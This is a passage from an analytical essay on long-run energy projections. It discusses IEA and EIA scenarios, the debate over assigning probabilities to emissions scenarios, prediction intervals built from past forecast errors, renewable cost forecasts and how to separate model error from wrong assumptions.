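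Atkinson and Sieminski point out that fossil fuels still supplied 80.6% of the world's energy in 2024, compared with 87% in 2010, even though investment in renewables had grown enormously. Demand for oil, gas and coal each reached a record in 2025. Several governments have cut subsidies for electric cars or delayed bans on petrol cars. Atkinson and Sieminski therefore think oil demand is "unlikely" to level off as it does in Stated Policies. They consider the Net Zero scenario even less realistic than when it first appeared, though they accept that it can illustrate what reaching net zero would take.

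Evans argues that the Current Policies scenario is far from business as usual, because it "effectively" assumes that governments abandon their plans. In the scenario, Japan and South Korea do not carry out their latest electricity plans, EU countries miss their dates for closing coal plants, and Brazil, Turkey and India do not introduce carbon trading as planned. Electric cars' share of sales never rises in India or the United States.

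"Abandon" is a little too strong. A government can fail to pass a law because it runs out of time or loses a vote, and Current Policies also leaves out plans to weaken existing rules. But the examples show how much climate policy would have to fail, in many countries at once, for the scenario to come true. The scenario's history also partly supports Evans. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 are about 10 billion tonnes lower in the 2025 version than in the 2019 one, presumably in part because governments adopted new policies in the meantime.

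Atkinson and Sieminski find the Current Policies scenario more realistic, but they agree with the IEA that it is not business as usual, and they call its main assumption, that governments will make no further policy changes, "unlikely". Their view is consistent if it is a claim about the result. They may expect policies to change and still think that oil demand will end up close to the Current Policies figure, for example because poorer countries grow quickly or drivers keep buying petrol cars. In the notation used earlier, a claim that the assumptions will hold concerns p(xᵢ), while a claim that demand will be near 113 million barrels a day concerns p(y).

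Neither side disputes that oil demand would keep growing if policies did not change and new technology spread slowly, so they are arguing about how likely that is. Their wording shows which future each treats as the default. Atkinson and Sieminski call the IEA's scenarios "forecasts" throughout, as the Institute for Energy Research did. The headline of Evans's 2025 analysis says that fossil fuel use "will peak before 2030" unless governments abandon their stated policies, treating Stated Policies as the default and Current Policies as a departure from it.

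The choice of scenario affects estimates of how much companies will need to invest. Atkinson and Sieminski estimate that companies will need to spend an additional $750 billion on oil and gas exploration over the coming decade if the world follows Current Policies. In Stated Policies, the shortfall at current spending levels is $300 billion.

Birol told the Financial Times that the IEA does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. "We just put the scenarios on the table," he said. He added that some people found the Current Policies scenario very optimistic and others found it very pessimistic.

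The agency does judge likelihood elsewhere. In 2020 it effectively dismissed Current Policies as implausible. The 2025 outlook says that sustained growth in coal demand "appears highly unlikely" and that warming above 1.5°C within about a decade is "all but certain". To build Stated Policies, the IEA also has to decide which plans governments are likely to carry out.

Those decisions about individual plans do not give a probability for the whole scenario. Suppose ten governments each have a plan with an 80% chance of success, and the plans are independent. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. On average, eight succeed. A scenario that assumes every plan succeeds is therefore unlikely to come true exactly, but it is much closer to the average outcome than one that assumes none do.

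Real plans are not independent, because a recession or a change of political mood could stop many of them at once. All of them failing is therefore much more likely than in the example. And if each plan had only a 20% chance of succeeding, the set with no plans would be closer to the outcome. Evans and the critics of Stated Policies disagree mostly about which of these probabilities is more accurate.

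### The 2026 edition and the Strait of Hormuz

The IEA published its next outlook on 19 November 2026, while shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was still restricted. By then the market had lost 2.8 billion barrels of Gulf oil to the conflict, equal to 140 days of the strait's normal traffic. Unlike EIA, whose cut-off date fell before the crisis, the IEA could take the crisis into account, but it kept its three main scenarios almost unchanged.

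It examined the crisis mainly through a new Additional Response Case, in which concern about energy security leads to faster electrification, greater efficiency and less reliance on imported fuel. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters report, compares this case with Stated Policies. In the new case, world oil demand is 97 million barrels a day in 2035, compared with just over 101 million in Stated Policies, and falls to 85 million by 2050. Gas demand is more than 300 billion cubic metres lower than in Stated Policies.

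The headline omits that the 4% cut in demand depends on how governments and markets respond to the war, and that the figure is the gap between two projections for 2035. Compared with actual demand of about 100 million barrels a day in 2024, the decline is about 3%.

The new case is structured like one of EIA's side cases, with Stated Policies as the baseline and a linked group of changes. It cannot show how much each change contributes. Reuters reports that electric vehicles alone displace more than 11 million barrels a day in the new case, well over the total difference of 4.4 million between it and Stated Policies. The 11 million figure presumably counts all electric vehicles, including the many already in Stated Policies.

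The IEA also calculated how much oil would still need to pass through the strait if the risks to shipping lasted. That amount falls from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026), an account of the agency's press release. This is probably part of the same case, though neither news report says so. If it is, lower consumption explains only a small part of the drop, because world demand falls by just a few million barrels a day. Most of the oil would have to come by other routes or from other producers. The Middle East remains the world's largest oil exporter in this case, which suggests that new routes around the strait account for much of the drop.

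According to Evans, the new outlook shows a world "on course for at least" 2.4°C of warming. Headwaters Wire gives a range of 2.5°C to 2.9°C for paths based on current or stated policies. The lower figure may come from the Additional Response Case, but neither article explains the difference. "On course" implies a forecast, while the press release ties its range to particular policies. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, counts five possible futures in the outlook and notes that fossil fuel demand falls only gradually in four of them. This count doesn't show how likely a gradual decline is, since the IEA chose how many futures to model.

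Birol repeated at the launch that the outlook contains several scenarios, "none of which are forecasts". He also said that he saw no "credible pathway for the energy world to return to the way it was before". The second statement is a forecast that rules out a return to the energy system of 2025, but it is too broad to help choose between 97 and 101 million barrels of oil a day in 2035.

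## Assigning probabilities to long-run energy outcomes

Birol's refusal to attach probabilities to the IEA's scenarios follows an old custom. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, writes that the first scenario planners, at the oil company Shell, the research institute SRI International and the consultancy GBN, adamantly opposed assigning probabilities to scenarios. They persuaded most of their successors, though Millett thinks the question is far from settled.

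### The dispute over the IPCC's emissions scenarios

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* and named none as the most likely. Most of the people who developed the scenarios defended a description of the six main ones as "equally sound". The scenarios are based on narratives called "storylines", each with several sets of figures that fit it. In the A1 storyline, the world economy grows quickly and poor regions catch up. In one version of A1, the world runs mainly on fossil fuels, and carbon dioxide in the air triples by 2100. In B1, economies shift towards services, use cleaner technology and share wealth more equally.

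Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. He made the case at greater length in *Climate Change* (2006), starting from the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequences. A politician choosing between spending on climate, housing and clean water needs to know both. If scientists supply only the consequences, politicians will have to guess what the scientists think the odds are.

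Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied to the 2001 article within weeks. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They thought that probabilities for social choices had no sound basis, because researchers can't rerun the twenty-first century and count the results as a physicist can with an experiment.

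That July, as Schneider had predicted, climate scientists who wanted to calculate the odds of different amounts of warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely, because the IPCC had given them no other basis for weighting them. The resulting probabilities depend on how the scenario writers happened to divide up the future, so equal weighting is not neutral. Three of the six main scenarios belong to the A1 storyline, and the other three storylines have one each. A1 therefore gets a probability of 50% if the six scenarios are weighted equally, but 25% if the four storylines are.

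Schneider's evidence about the odds themselves is weaker. He asked lecture audiences whether they found "egalitarian sharing" (B1) more probable than "business as usual/personal gain" (the fossil-fuel version of A1). No more than half a dozen people out of thousands did. The wording favoured that answer, and people voting by show of hands can see how their neighbours vote. Even a fair vote would only have ranked two extremes, without showing how likely either is. Schneider also acknowledged that any single path has practically zero probability, so the odds have to refer to ranges of emissions or groups of similar paths.

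He asked colleagues who rejected probabilities why they were not all working to stop the next 10-kilometre asteroid. He answered that the odds of a collision are about one in 100 million a year, whereas he put the chance of "nasty" climate events at one in two or higher. The comparison shows that odds matter when governments set priorities. But scientists can estimate collision odds from past impacts, and they have no such record for a century of climate policy.

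The alternative that Grubler and Nakicenovic proposed is also incomplete, because 40 scenarios cannot cover all the potential outcomes and none of these 40 included any new climate policy. Their objection is also stronger for some social choices than for others. Statisticians routinely publish probabilities for population growth, which depends on the choices of millions of couples, because birth rates usually change slowly and have a long record. A legislature's vote on a carbon tax depends on a few hundred people and may have no precedent. A published probability could even influence the vote, for instance if supporters give up on a bill that experts expect to fail.

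The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) set out the arguments for and against having experts assign probabilities. Supporters point out that experts can use established techniques to control known biases in judgement, and that decision-makers guessing on their own will not use them. Opponents say that a precise probability could hide how little anyone knows, because climate change involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that researchers do not know, or do not agree on, the right models and inputs.

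### Why detailed storylines can cause overconfidence

In 2008, the energy researchers Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that scenarios without probabilities can do harm. They thought that a few detailed storylines were more likely to narrow planners' idea of what might happen, even though planners often use storylines to broaden it.

Adding detail to a storyline can only make it less probable, but most people find a detailed storyline more probable. Suppose a storyline has five steps: a heatwave, a new government, a carbon tax, cheap batteries and a halving of oil demand. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole storyline has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. It may feel much more likely because each step seems to follow from the last.

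A detailed storyline also makes it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same result. For example, a long recession could halve oil demand without a carbon tax. A reader absorbed in the storyline may therefore overestimate its probability and underestimate the total probability that demand will halve.

Experiments, including some with lawyers predicting how trials will end, support the first effect. Morgan and Keith were applying general findings about human judgement, so it is less certain how strongly the effect influences experienced energy planners. Storylines also have benefits that a set of probabilities lacks. According to van Vuuren (2008), they keep the many parts of a scenario consistent and force modellers and users to think more creatively.

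Morgan later discussed some alternatives, as reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Putting the estimate back in estimates* (2014). Analysts can calculate the highest and lowest plausible values, but the range between them soon becomes too wide to be useful. They could also use models that become simpler for later years, since extra detail about 2050 suggests knowledge that nobody has. Most modellers have instead added detail.

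The criticism of storylines applies less to EIA's side cases, which have almost no storyline. But a narrow range of numbers can also make people overconfident. Researchers can check for overconfidence by comparing old outlooks with what happened.

### Intervals from a publisher's past errors

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, worked out how far EIA's projections had missed in the past and drew an interval of that width around the newest one. Morgan was one of the authors. They compared outlooks from 1982 to 2016 with actual values from 1985 to 2015 for 18 quantities, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. For each projection they calculated the relative error

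ε = ŷ/*y* − 1

where ŷ is the projected value and *y* the actual one. They grouped the errors by horizon, the number of years between the outlook and the year it describes, because errors tend to grow with time.

For prices they used ln(ŷ/y) instead of the relative error. If an agency projects a gas price of $10 and the actual price is $4, the relative error is +150%. If it projects $4 and the price is $10, the relative error is only −60%, although both projections were wrong by a factor of 2.5. On the logarithmic scale the two errors are +0.92 and −0.92.

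The following example uses invented numbers. An agency has published five projections of electricity demand ten years ahead, and the results are now known.

| Projected demand | Actual demand | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 200 | −10% |
| 255 | 250 | +2% |
| 260 | 250 | +4% |
| 318 | 300 | +6% |
| 354 | 300 | +18% |

The agency now projects demand of 400 in ten years. The simplest approach is to divide 400 by one plus each past error, which gives five possible outcomes from 339 to 444. The middle one is 385, because the agency's past projections were typically 4% too high and this approach assumes the next one will be too.

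An analyst who doubts that the bias will continue can subtract the middle error of 4% from all five errors. The outcomes then run from 351 to 465, with 400 in the middle.

A forecaster can also replace the five errors with a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution that is centred on zero and has the same standard deviation, 10%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so there is an 80% chance that the error will be between −12.8% and +12.8%, which puts demand between 355 and 459.

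Kaack and colleagues tested these three approaches and a fourth, which uses a normal distribution based on how much the quantity itself has changed over periods of the same length. The fourth approach doesn't use the agency's record, so it is useful for a publisher with only a short one.

To compare the methods, they needed a score that rewards an interval for being narrow but penalises it for missing the outcome. They used the continuous ranked probability score:

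score = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

*X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E means the average over all possible draws. A lower score is better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error. The table gives the scores of three invented forecasts under two outcomes. Each forecast with three values treats them as equally likely.

| Forecast | Score if demand is 400 | Score if demand is 460 |
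|---|---|---|
| 400 only | 0 | 60 |
| 380, 400 or 420 | 4 | 51 |
| 340, 400 or 460 | 13 | 33 |

The wide forecast loses a little when the central projection is right and gains much more when it is badly wrong.

Kaack and colleagues used data up to 2002 to set up the methods and tested them on outlooks from 2003 to 2014. The normal distribution based on past errors was best for nine of the 18 quantities, the centred version of the raw errors for four, and the distribution based on historical changes for three. The version that carried past bias forward was best only for coal production and household energy use. EIA's bias had been mostly inconsistent, so correcting for it usually made the projection worse.

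The AEO's own cases were a poor measure of uncertainty. On average, the range from the lowest to the highest case contained only 14% of the actual values. EIA never presented that range as a prediction interval, so the low coverage does not mean that it made a mistake.

These intervals partly avoid the problem of social choices, because EIA holds laws fixed in its baseline and its past errors therefore include the effects of laws that later changed. The interval allows for new policy without anyone estimating the chance that a particular bill passes. This works only if policy keeps changing about as much as it did before. Kaack and colleagues acknowledge that errors from one period may not resemble those of the next, because EIA revises its models and the energy system changes.

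The method also needs more data than most publishers have. Leaving the +18% error out of the invented example reduces the standard deviation from 10% to 7% and narrows the 80% interval from 355–459 to 366–441. Kaack and colleagues had about 30 outlooks, and their ranking covers horizons of only two to nine years. A reader who wants an interval for the 2026 AEO's projection for 2050 needs errors at a horizon of about 25 years. Even 20-year errors could come only from outlooks published by 1996, because the data ended in 2015. Long-range errors are hardly independent, because many of the same unforeseen events cause errors in neighbouring outlooks. A normal distribution may also understate the chance of extreme errors, which are common in energy forecasting.

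### Expert judgement and statistical models

Nobody has a record of errors for projections to 2100. Webster noted that the IPCC's 2001 report gave the warming expected by 2100 as a range without probabilities, although the IPCC had encouraged contributors to quantify uncertainty as far as possible. Several research groups responded by assigning probabilities to the inputs.

Forest, Webster and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty Analysis of Global Climate Change Projections*, used expert judgement to set distributions for eight factors that drive emissions. They used twentieth-century observations to narrow the possible values of three climate properties. They then ran their model many times with values drawn by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from each slice, so even a modest number of runs includes the extremes.

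Without climate policy, average projected warming from 1990 to 2100 was 2.5°C, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 5.3°C. With a stringent policy, the average fell to 1.6°C and the interval to 0.7 to 3.2°C. The group gave a separate distribution for each case, so it did not have to say how likely the policy was. This answers much of Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection, because the political choice remains an assumption and the probabilities describe what might follow from it. But the eight emissions factors still depend on expert judgement, and some of them are social.

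Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington, and colleagues relied more on historical data. In 2017, they split emissions into population, income per person and carbon per unit of income, much like the inputs in the earlier worked example. They fitted a statistical model to each country's history from 1960 to 2010 and simulated many possible futures. In these simulations, median warming by 2100 was 3.2°C, and the chance of staying below 2°C was 5%.

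That study's results depend heavily on the period its data cover. In the IEA's 2025 Current Policies Scenario, warming reaches only 2.9°C in 2100, even with no new policies. The IEA used a different model, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but one likely reason for the gap is that solar power became much cheaper after 2010, when the study's data end.

Researchers at Resources for the Future and their partners made a set of projections to 2300. They took population from a statistical model and combined a model of economic growth with the views of economists. They also asked about ten specialists for ranges of future emissions at different rates of growth, allowing for any policy changes the specialists expected. This makes the projections closer to a real forecast than the MIT distributions were, but a reader who disagrees with the specialists about policy cannot easily remove their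 assumptions.

Experts can also be overconfident. In 2006, Klaus Keller and colleagues presented probabilistic projections of carbon dioxide emissions that, according to NASA Earth Observatory, extended far beyond the range of published scenarios. Keller gave the example of the electron's weight, which physicists could measure repeatedly. The range they reported between 1955 and the mid-1960s did not include the value accepted today. A wider range is not necessarily better, though, and it will take decades to find out whether Keller's was too wide.

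Some researchers keep the existing scenarios and weight them by how likely they are. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* describes a way to do this for the pathways that climate modellers use. Each pathway fixes the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and climate models calculate the emissions that would produce it. The researchers compare these emissions with five sets of probabilistic simulations from four models of the economy and climate. The more often a pathway's emissions occur in the simulations, the higher its weight. The researchers find that SSP5-8.5, a pathway with very high emissions, is unlikely after 2050.

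These weights show only how likely the pathways are relative to one another. Like the weights that Adrian and colleagues put on the Federal Reserve's scenarios, they cannot account for a future that no pathway describes. They also carry over any error in the simulations. If all four models underestimate how long countries will keep burning coal, SSP5-8.5 will look less likely than it is.

### Technology cost forecasts tested on past data

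Technology costs have followed steadier trends than policy has. EIA's learning curve for new power plants, which ties costs to the total built so far, is an example of Wright's law. Under Moore's law, costs instead fall by a fixed percentage each year. EIA chooses one learning rate and obtains one cost. Forecasters can also measure how much a technology's costs have varied around their trend and use that variation to calculate an interval for future costs.

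In a simple version, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The forecaster estimates the constant from *m* years of data. After τ years, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term comes from the noise of future years. The τ²/*m* term comes from estimating the trend with a limited record, since a small error in the trend throws the forecast off by more each year. With 25 years of data and a 25-year horizon, the two terms contribute equally. In that case, if σ is 0.1, or about 10% a year, the 80% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.5 times the median cost.

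Researchers have tested methods of this kind more thoroughly than most energy forecasts. They hide the later part of a technology's cost history, forecast it from the earlier part, and count how often the actual costs fall inside the forecast interval. Across more than 50 historical data sets, the errors the approach predicted have matched the actual errors well.

In 2022, Rupert Way and colleagues made probabilistic cost forecasts for the whole energy system. For each scenario, they fixed how fast each technology grew and used Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to its cumulative production, to calculate a distribution of costs. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves. They concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably be cheaper than keeping them. That conclusion depends on whether production causes costs to fall. If solar panels get cheaper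 every year regardless of how many are built, as Moore's law implies, building them faster saves less. The two laws have predicted past costs about equally well, because production has usually grown exponentially while costs fell.

A study from November 2026 extends the method to individual countries. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, collected about 20,000 data points on solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68. They calculated the cost of a unit of electricity as

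cost = (*I* × *C* + *O*) / *Y*

where *I* is the investment per kilowatt of capacity, *C* is the share of it that investors must recover each year, *O* is the yearly operating cost and *Y* is the electricity that each kilowatt produces in a year.

The investment in a solar or wind project can be divided into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar power, the cost of each part has fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen at all, possibly because larger turbines are harder to install. If these trends continue, electricity in 2050 will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour from solar and $43 from wind, in 2020 dollars. The cost of wind power would eventually level off near $35.

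The $8 figure comes from Moore's law and is probably too low. It agrees with Wright's law only if solar and wind power keep expanding at their current exponential rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would then supply all useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow. When they use Wright's law with Way's slower scenarios, the median for solar rises to between $12 and $15. They call the difference small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast, but it is an increase of at least 50%.

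They also hold interest rates constant, although the cost of capital explains about a quarter of the variation in solar costs between countries and 40% of the variation in wind costs. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow for a country whose interest rates may change sharply.

Data from many countries provide less evidence than the same number of independent series would. Solar installation costs in 42 countries moved together so closely that they amounted to only about five independent series. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their model with later observed investment costs in a selection of countries. Nearly all the observations fell within the 95% intervals, but the solar forecasts were too high in every country. If countries share the same trends, these overestimates are closer to one error than to several.

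### Comparing the cost forecasts with existing scenarios

Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with scenarios in the database behind the IPCC's 2022 report. They excluded scenarios that had failed the IPCC's checks or contained impossible values, such as negative costs. According to the supplement, this left 741 solar scenarios and 516 wind scenarios, although the main text refers to about 570 projections from 13 models.

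For each scenario, they used the world's solar or wind capacity in 2040 to forecast the American investment cost, then compared the scenario's own cost with the forecast distribution. About 85% of the solar scenarios had costs above the forecast median, compared with 38% of the wind scenarios. For both technologies, costs varied less across the scenarios than in the forecast distribution, so the scenarios' spread understates the uncertainty.

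Modellers built many of the solar scenarios before 2020, so their costs for that year were projections, and almost all were too high. Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected for this by multiplying each scenario's 2040 cost by the ratio of the actual 2020 cost to the one the modellers had assumed. Suppose a scenario has solar costs falling by half, from $1,500 per kilowatt in 2020 to $750 in 2040. If the actual 2020 cost was $1,000, the corrected 2040 cost is $500, which is still a fall of half.

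After the correction, only 25% of the solar scenarios were above the median. Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that outdated data, more than the workings of the models, caused the original mismatch. Their evidence supports this, though most of the scenarios are now below the median rather than above it. The correction is also incomplete because, in many models, cheaper solar power would lead companies to build more of it, which would change the capacity in 2040 as well as the cost.

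An old scenario may look improbable because its story is implausible or because its starting data are out of date. New data can quickly fix the second problem, whereas weighting the scenario by its apparent likelihood would also discount a story that may still be plausible.

### Breaks in policy and technology

All these methods depend on the past, either through data or through experts who learned from it, so they may all give wrong results if policy or technology changes abruptly. Guivarch lists several reasons why long-run scenarios are deeply uncertain, including possible surprises and competing theories of how people make choices. More data of the same kind would not remove either of these.

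The oil embargoes of the 1970s were such a break. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab reviewed energy forecasts made between 1950 and 1980. The forecasters did not foresee that the American economy would respond to the embargoes by using energy more efficiently. Most of their forecasts were too high, and they underestimated their uncertainty. An interval based on errors from the calm years before 1973 would probably have been too narrow as well.

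But the record does include some surprises. Kaack and colleagues' data cover the 1986 collapse in oil prices and the swings after 2007, and some past energy projections missed by several hundred percent. Intervals based on such errors are wide, so they make some allowance for another price shock, whatever its cause. These intervals are less reliable for a quantity like electricity demand, which hardly grew in the years before 2016 but may now rise quickly because of data centres.

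Supporters of probabilities reply that leaving them out of a publication does not remove them from decisions. Suppose a utility can spend $100 million on a reserve plant that would prevent a loss of $400 million if demand is high. On average, the plant pays for itself only if the chance of high demand is above 25%. Managers who want the lowest average cost and decide not to build are acting as if the chance were lower, even if they never write down a number. They could instead choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, which requires no probabilities. But they would still have to decide which disasters to consider, and ignoring one has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

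This reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that an expert's probability will be better than the managers' own. The best evidence that it will be comes from forecasts about a decade ahead, where intervals based on past errors did better than the range of AEO cases, and from technologies with long cost records. No comparable test exists for emissions in 2100 or for the chance that Congress will pass a particular law. For choices that depend on such outcomes, separate distributions with and without the policy are easier to defend than a single one that includes a guess about whether it will be enacted.

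Forecasters can also assign a separate probability to a break, as Adrian and colleagues did with their backstop distribution. In the invented example, electricity demand had an 80% chance of falling between 355 and 459. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a break that makes the agency's record irrelevant, and that demand would then have only a 30% chance of falling in that range. The overall chance drops to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%, or 75%. The 10% is a judgement that isn't based on any record, but readers can see it and substitute their own. A reader who puts the chance of a break at 50% would get an overall chance of 55%.

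## Testing past projections against what happened

Kaack and colleagues built their intervals from EIA's past errors without distinguishing those caused by a faulty model from those that arose because Congress changed the law. The intervals are enough to estimate how far off the next projection may be. But judging the model requires separating the two causes, and a chart of projected and actual values doesn't show which one produced an error.

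### Model error and scenario deviation

Howerton and Lessler split the gap between a projection and the outcome into two parts. In their notation, slightly adapted, P_m is the model's result, P_true is what the real world would do under given conditions, xᵢ is the set of conditions the modellers assumed, and x_actual is the set that came about:

P_m(*y* | xᵢ) − P_true(*y* | x_actual) = [P_m(*y* | xᵢ) − P_true(*y* | xᵢ)] + [P_true(*y* | xᵢ) − P_true(*y* | x_actual)]

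The first bracket is the model error, the difference between the projection and what would have happened if its assumptions had come true. The second is the scenario deviation, which arises because those assumptions did not come true.

Errors in a projection's assumptions and errors in its model can cancel. Suppose three agencies project energy use ten years ahead, with today's level set at 100, and all assume that the economy will grow by 30%. A recession holds growth to 15%, and energy use reaches only 104. With 30% growth, it would have reached 112.

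| | Projection | Gap from the outcome of 104 | Model error | Scenario deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 105 | +1 | −7 | +8 |
| Agency B | 112 | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Agency C | 118 | +14 | +6 | +8 |

Agency A comes closest to the outcome although it has the worst model, while Agency B has a perfect model and misses by 8. Howerton and Lessler suggest also adding the absolute values of the two parts of the error. The totals are then 15 for A, 8 for B and 14 for C.

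They argue that model error matters most, because people base decisions on the results for the modelled scenarios. If the fast growth had happened, a utility that relied on Agency A would have prepared for 105 and needed 112. But nobody can observe the 112, because the fast growth didn't happen.

Agency A can at least rerun its model with the actual growth of 15%. Suppose the result is 102, only 2 below the outcome. The model's error at the assumed growth of 30% is still −7, because it responds too weakly to economic growth. Howerton and Lessler point out more generally that models with equal errors under the actual conditions can have very different errors under the assumed ones.

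### Three ways to estimate model error

The simplest approach is to test only the projections whose assumptions came close to reality. If the American economy grew by 1.8% a year, for example, an evaluator might test EIA's baseline, which assumes 1.7%, and ignore the cases with 1.2% and 2.2%. This requires a published scenario with nearly correct assumptions and a rule for how close they must be. If the rule is too loose, errors caused by wrong assumptions will be attributed to the model, but a strict rule may leave no projections to test. Howerton and Lessler recommend this approach only when the other two are impossible.

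Another approach uses projections for many places where conditions turned out to differ from one place to the next. An agency that publishes projections for all 50 states could rerun its model for each state with the growth that state actually had, then subtract actual energy use from the result. Evaluators then fit a curve to the 50 errors. For Agency A, the curve would show the error rising with economic growth, and evaluators could read off the error at 30% growth. The method relies on the modellers to rerun the model without using anything they have learned since, although they have an incentive to cheat. It also assumes that the states' actual growth rates are unrelated to the model's errors.

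Evaluators can also estimate the missing observation instead of rerunning the model. They use data from the 50 states to work out how energy use varies with economic growth, estimate how much energy each state would have used if its economy had grown by 30%, and compare that with the projection. But they need to account for other differences between states, such as climate and industry, and a simple statistical curve can miss thresholds that a detailed model would capture. Howerton and Lessler prefer this method when a good statistical model of the outcomes is available. They think comparing the results with those from reruns is probably the most robust strategy.

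Both of the methods that use many places were designed with epidemics in mind, where vaccination rates differ from state to state. They are harder to apply to energy because American states share a world oil price and a federal tax code. Comparing states can't show, for example, what would have happened if Congress had let the solar tax credit lapse. Laws vary more between countries, but countries also differ in many other ways.

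### EIA's review of its own record

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (March 2026) compares the agency's outlooks since 2005 with what happened. It covers most of the side cases, which earlier reviews left out, but no longer includes tables of average percentage errors. The text gives the direction of most misses, so readers have to work out their size from a data file.

American energy use stayed fairly flat from the mid-2000s, while successive editions projected growth. Coal use fell faster than projected, and natural gas and crude oil production and wind and solar generation grew faster. Electricity prices and nuclear output were fairly close to the baseline.

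EIA names causes for these misses without sorting them or measuring how much each one contributed. They fall into three groups.

| Cause | What changed | Effect on EIA's projections |
|---|---|---|
| Law | New efficiency standards, building codes and parts of the Inflation Reduction Act | Energy use too high |
| Law | Repeated extensions of tax credits, state renewable energy targets | Wind and solar too low |
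| Law | Rules on power plant emissions | Coal too high |
| Law | End of restrictions on crude oil exports in 2015 | Oil exports too low |
| Economic shocks | The 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic | Energy use too high |
| Technology | Longer horizontal wells and better hydraulic fracturing | Gas and oil output too low, gas prices too high |
| Technology | Cheaper and more productive wind and solar plants | Wind and solar too low |

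Some causes led to further errors. Cheap shale gas displaced coal in power stations, so misjudging drilling technology also made the coal projections wrong. EIA also mentions a long-term shift towards activities that use less energy, a trend that fits none of the groups well.

The effects of new laws are clearly scenario deviation, because EIA said it was holding the law fixed. So are most effects of the recession, since EIA takes economic growth from outside its model. The technology misses are harder to classify. EIA's estimates of how much a shale well will yield are inputs to its model, so a wrong estimate could count as a failed assumption. But EIA chose those estimates as its best reading of the geology and of technical progress, so calling the miss scenario deviation would excuse the agency for its own judgement.

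In some years, gas production exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case, in which EIA had assumed faster development. The high and low supply cases generally bracketed actual oil production, although EIA says that projections that assumed plentiful resources still underestimated how quickly it would rise. The cases therefore covered too small a range, at least for gas. This doesn't prove that the model's equations were wrong. If wells improved more than the case assumed, the model may still have calculated the effects of its inputs correctly.

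The electricity price projections may have been accurate partly by luck. Gas prices were lower than projected, and gas is a major cost of generating electricity, so electricity should have been cheaper than projected too. Since its price was close to the baseline, or only slightly below, EIA probably underestimated some other cost.

### How large the errors have been

Only the older reviews give percentages. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2015) compares the Reference cases of the 1994 to 2014 editions with data up to 2013. For most quantities, it gives the average absolute error and the share of projections that were too high.

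| Quantity | Average error | Share too high |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 4.9% | 54% |
| Total energy use | 6.8% | 81% |
| Natural gas production | 7.4% | 60% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 8.5% | 68% |
| Energy use per dollar of GDP | 10.0% | 93% |
| Coal use | 10.8% | 67% |
| Gas price for power plants, adjusted for inflation | 29.5% | 29% |
| Crude oil price, adjusted for inflation | 37.7% | 17% |
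| Net imports of natural gas | 54.5% | 75% |

Energy use is easier to project than prices because people replace cars, boilers and factories slowly. Projections of net imports have the largest percentage errors, partly because net imports can be a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a country uses 26 units of gas and produces 24, so it imports 2. A projection that gets use right but puts production at 23 is 4% too low on production, and its figure of 3 for imports is 50% too high.

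These averages combine projections for the next year with projections for more than 15 years ahead. The editions and years that EIA covers give 225 comparisons for most quantities, more than half of them for a year within five years of the edition. The averages are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of projections for 25 years ahead. Some long-range projections missed by much more than the average. Many editions before 2006 projected that oil would be below $35 a barrel in 2013, but the actual price was almost $100.

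A low average bias can hide long runs of errors in one direction. EIA's assumptions about economic growth were too high 46% of the time, close to the ideal 50%, but the earlier editions consistently assumed too little growth and those from 2001 to 2009 assumed too much. EIA explains that it assumes the economy returns to long-run trends and does not try to predict recessions, so its growth assumptions tend to lag behind events.

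The errors for gas also reversed. In the 2015 review, most projections had put gas production too high and gas prices too low. In the 2026 review, which starts with the 2005 edition, projected production was too low and projected prices were too high. But projections of energy use tended to be too high in both reviews. That tendency could easily persist, because EIA's baseline leaves out new laws, which have usually made the country more efficient.

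One of the errors EIA describes looks like model error rather than scenario deviation. In its earlier projections, the price of natural gas followed the price of oil, as it had in the market. After 2000 the two market prices stopped moving together, so even a correct oil price assumption would have produced the wrong gas price.

### Separating wrong inputs from a wrong model

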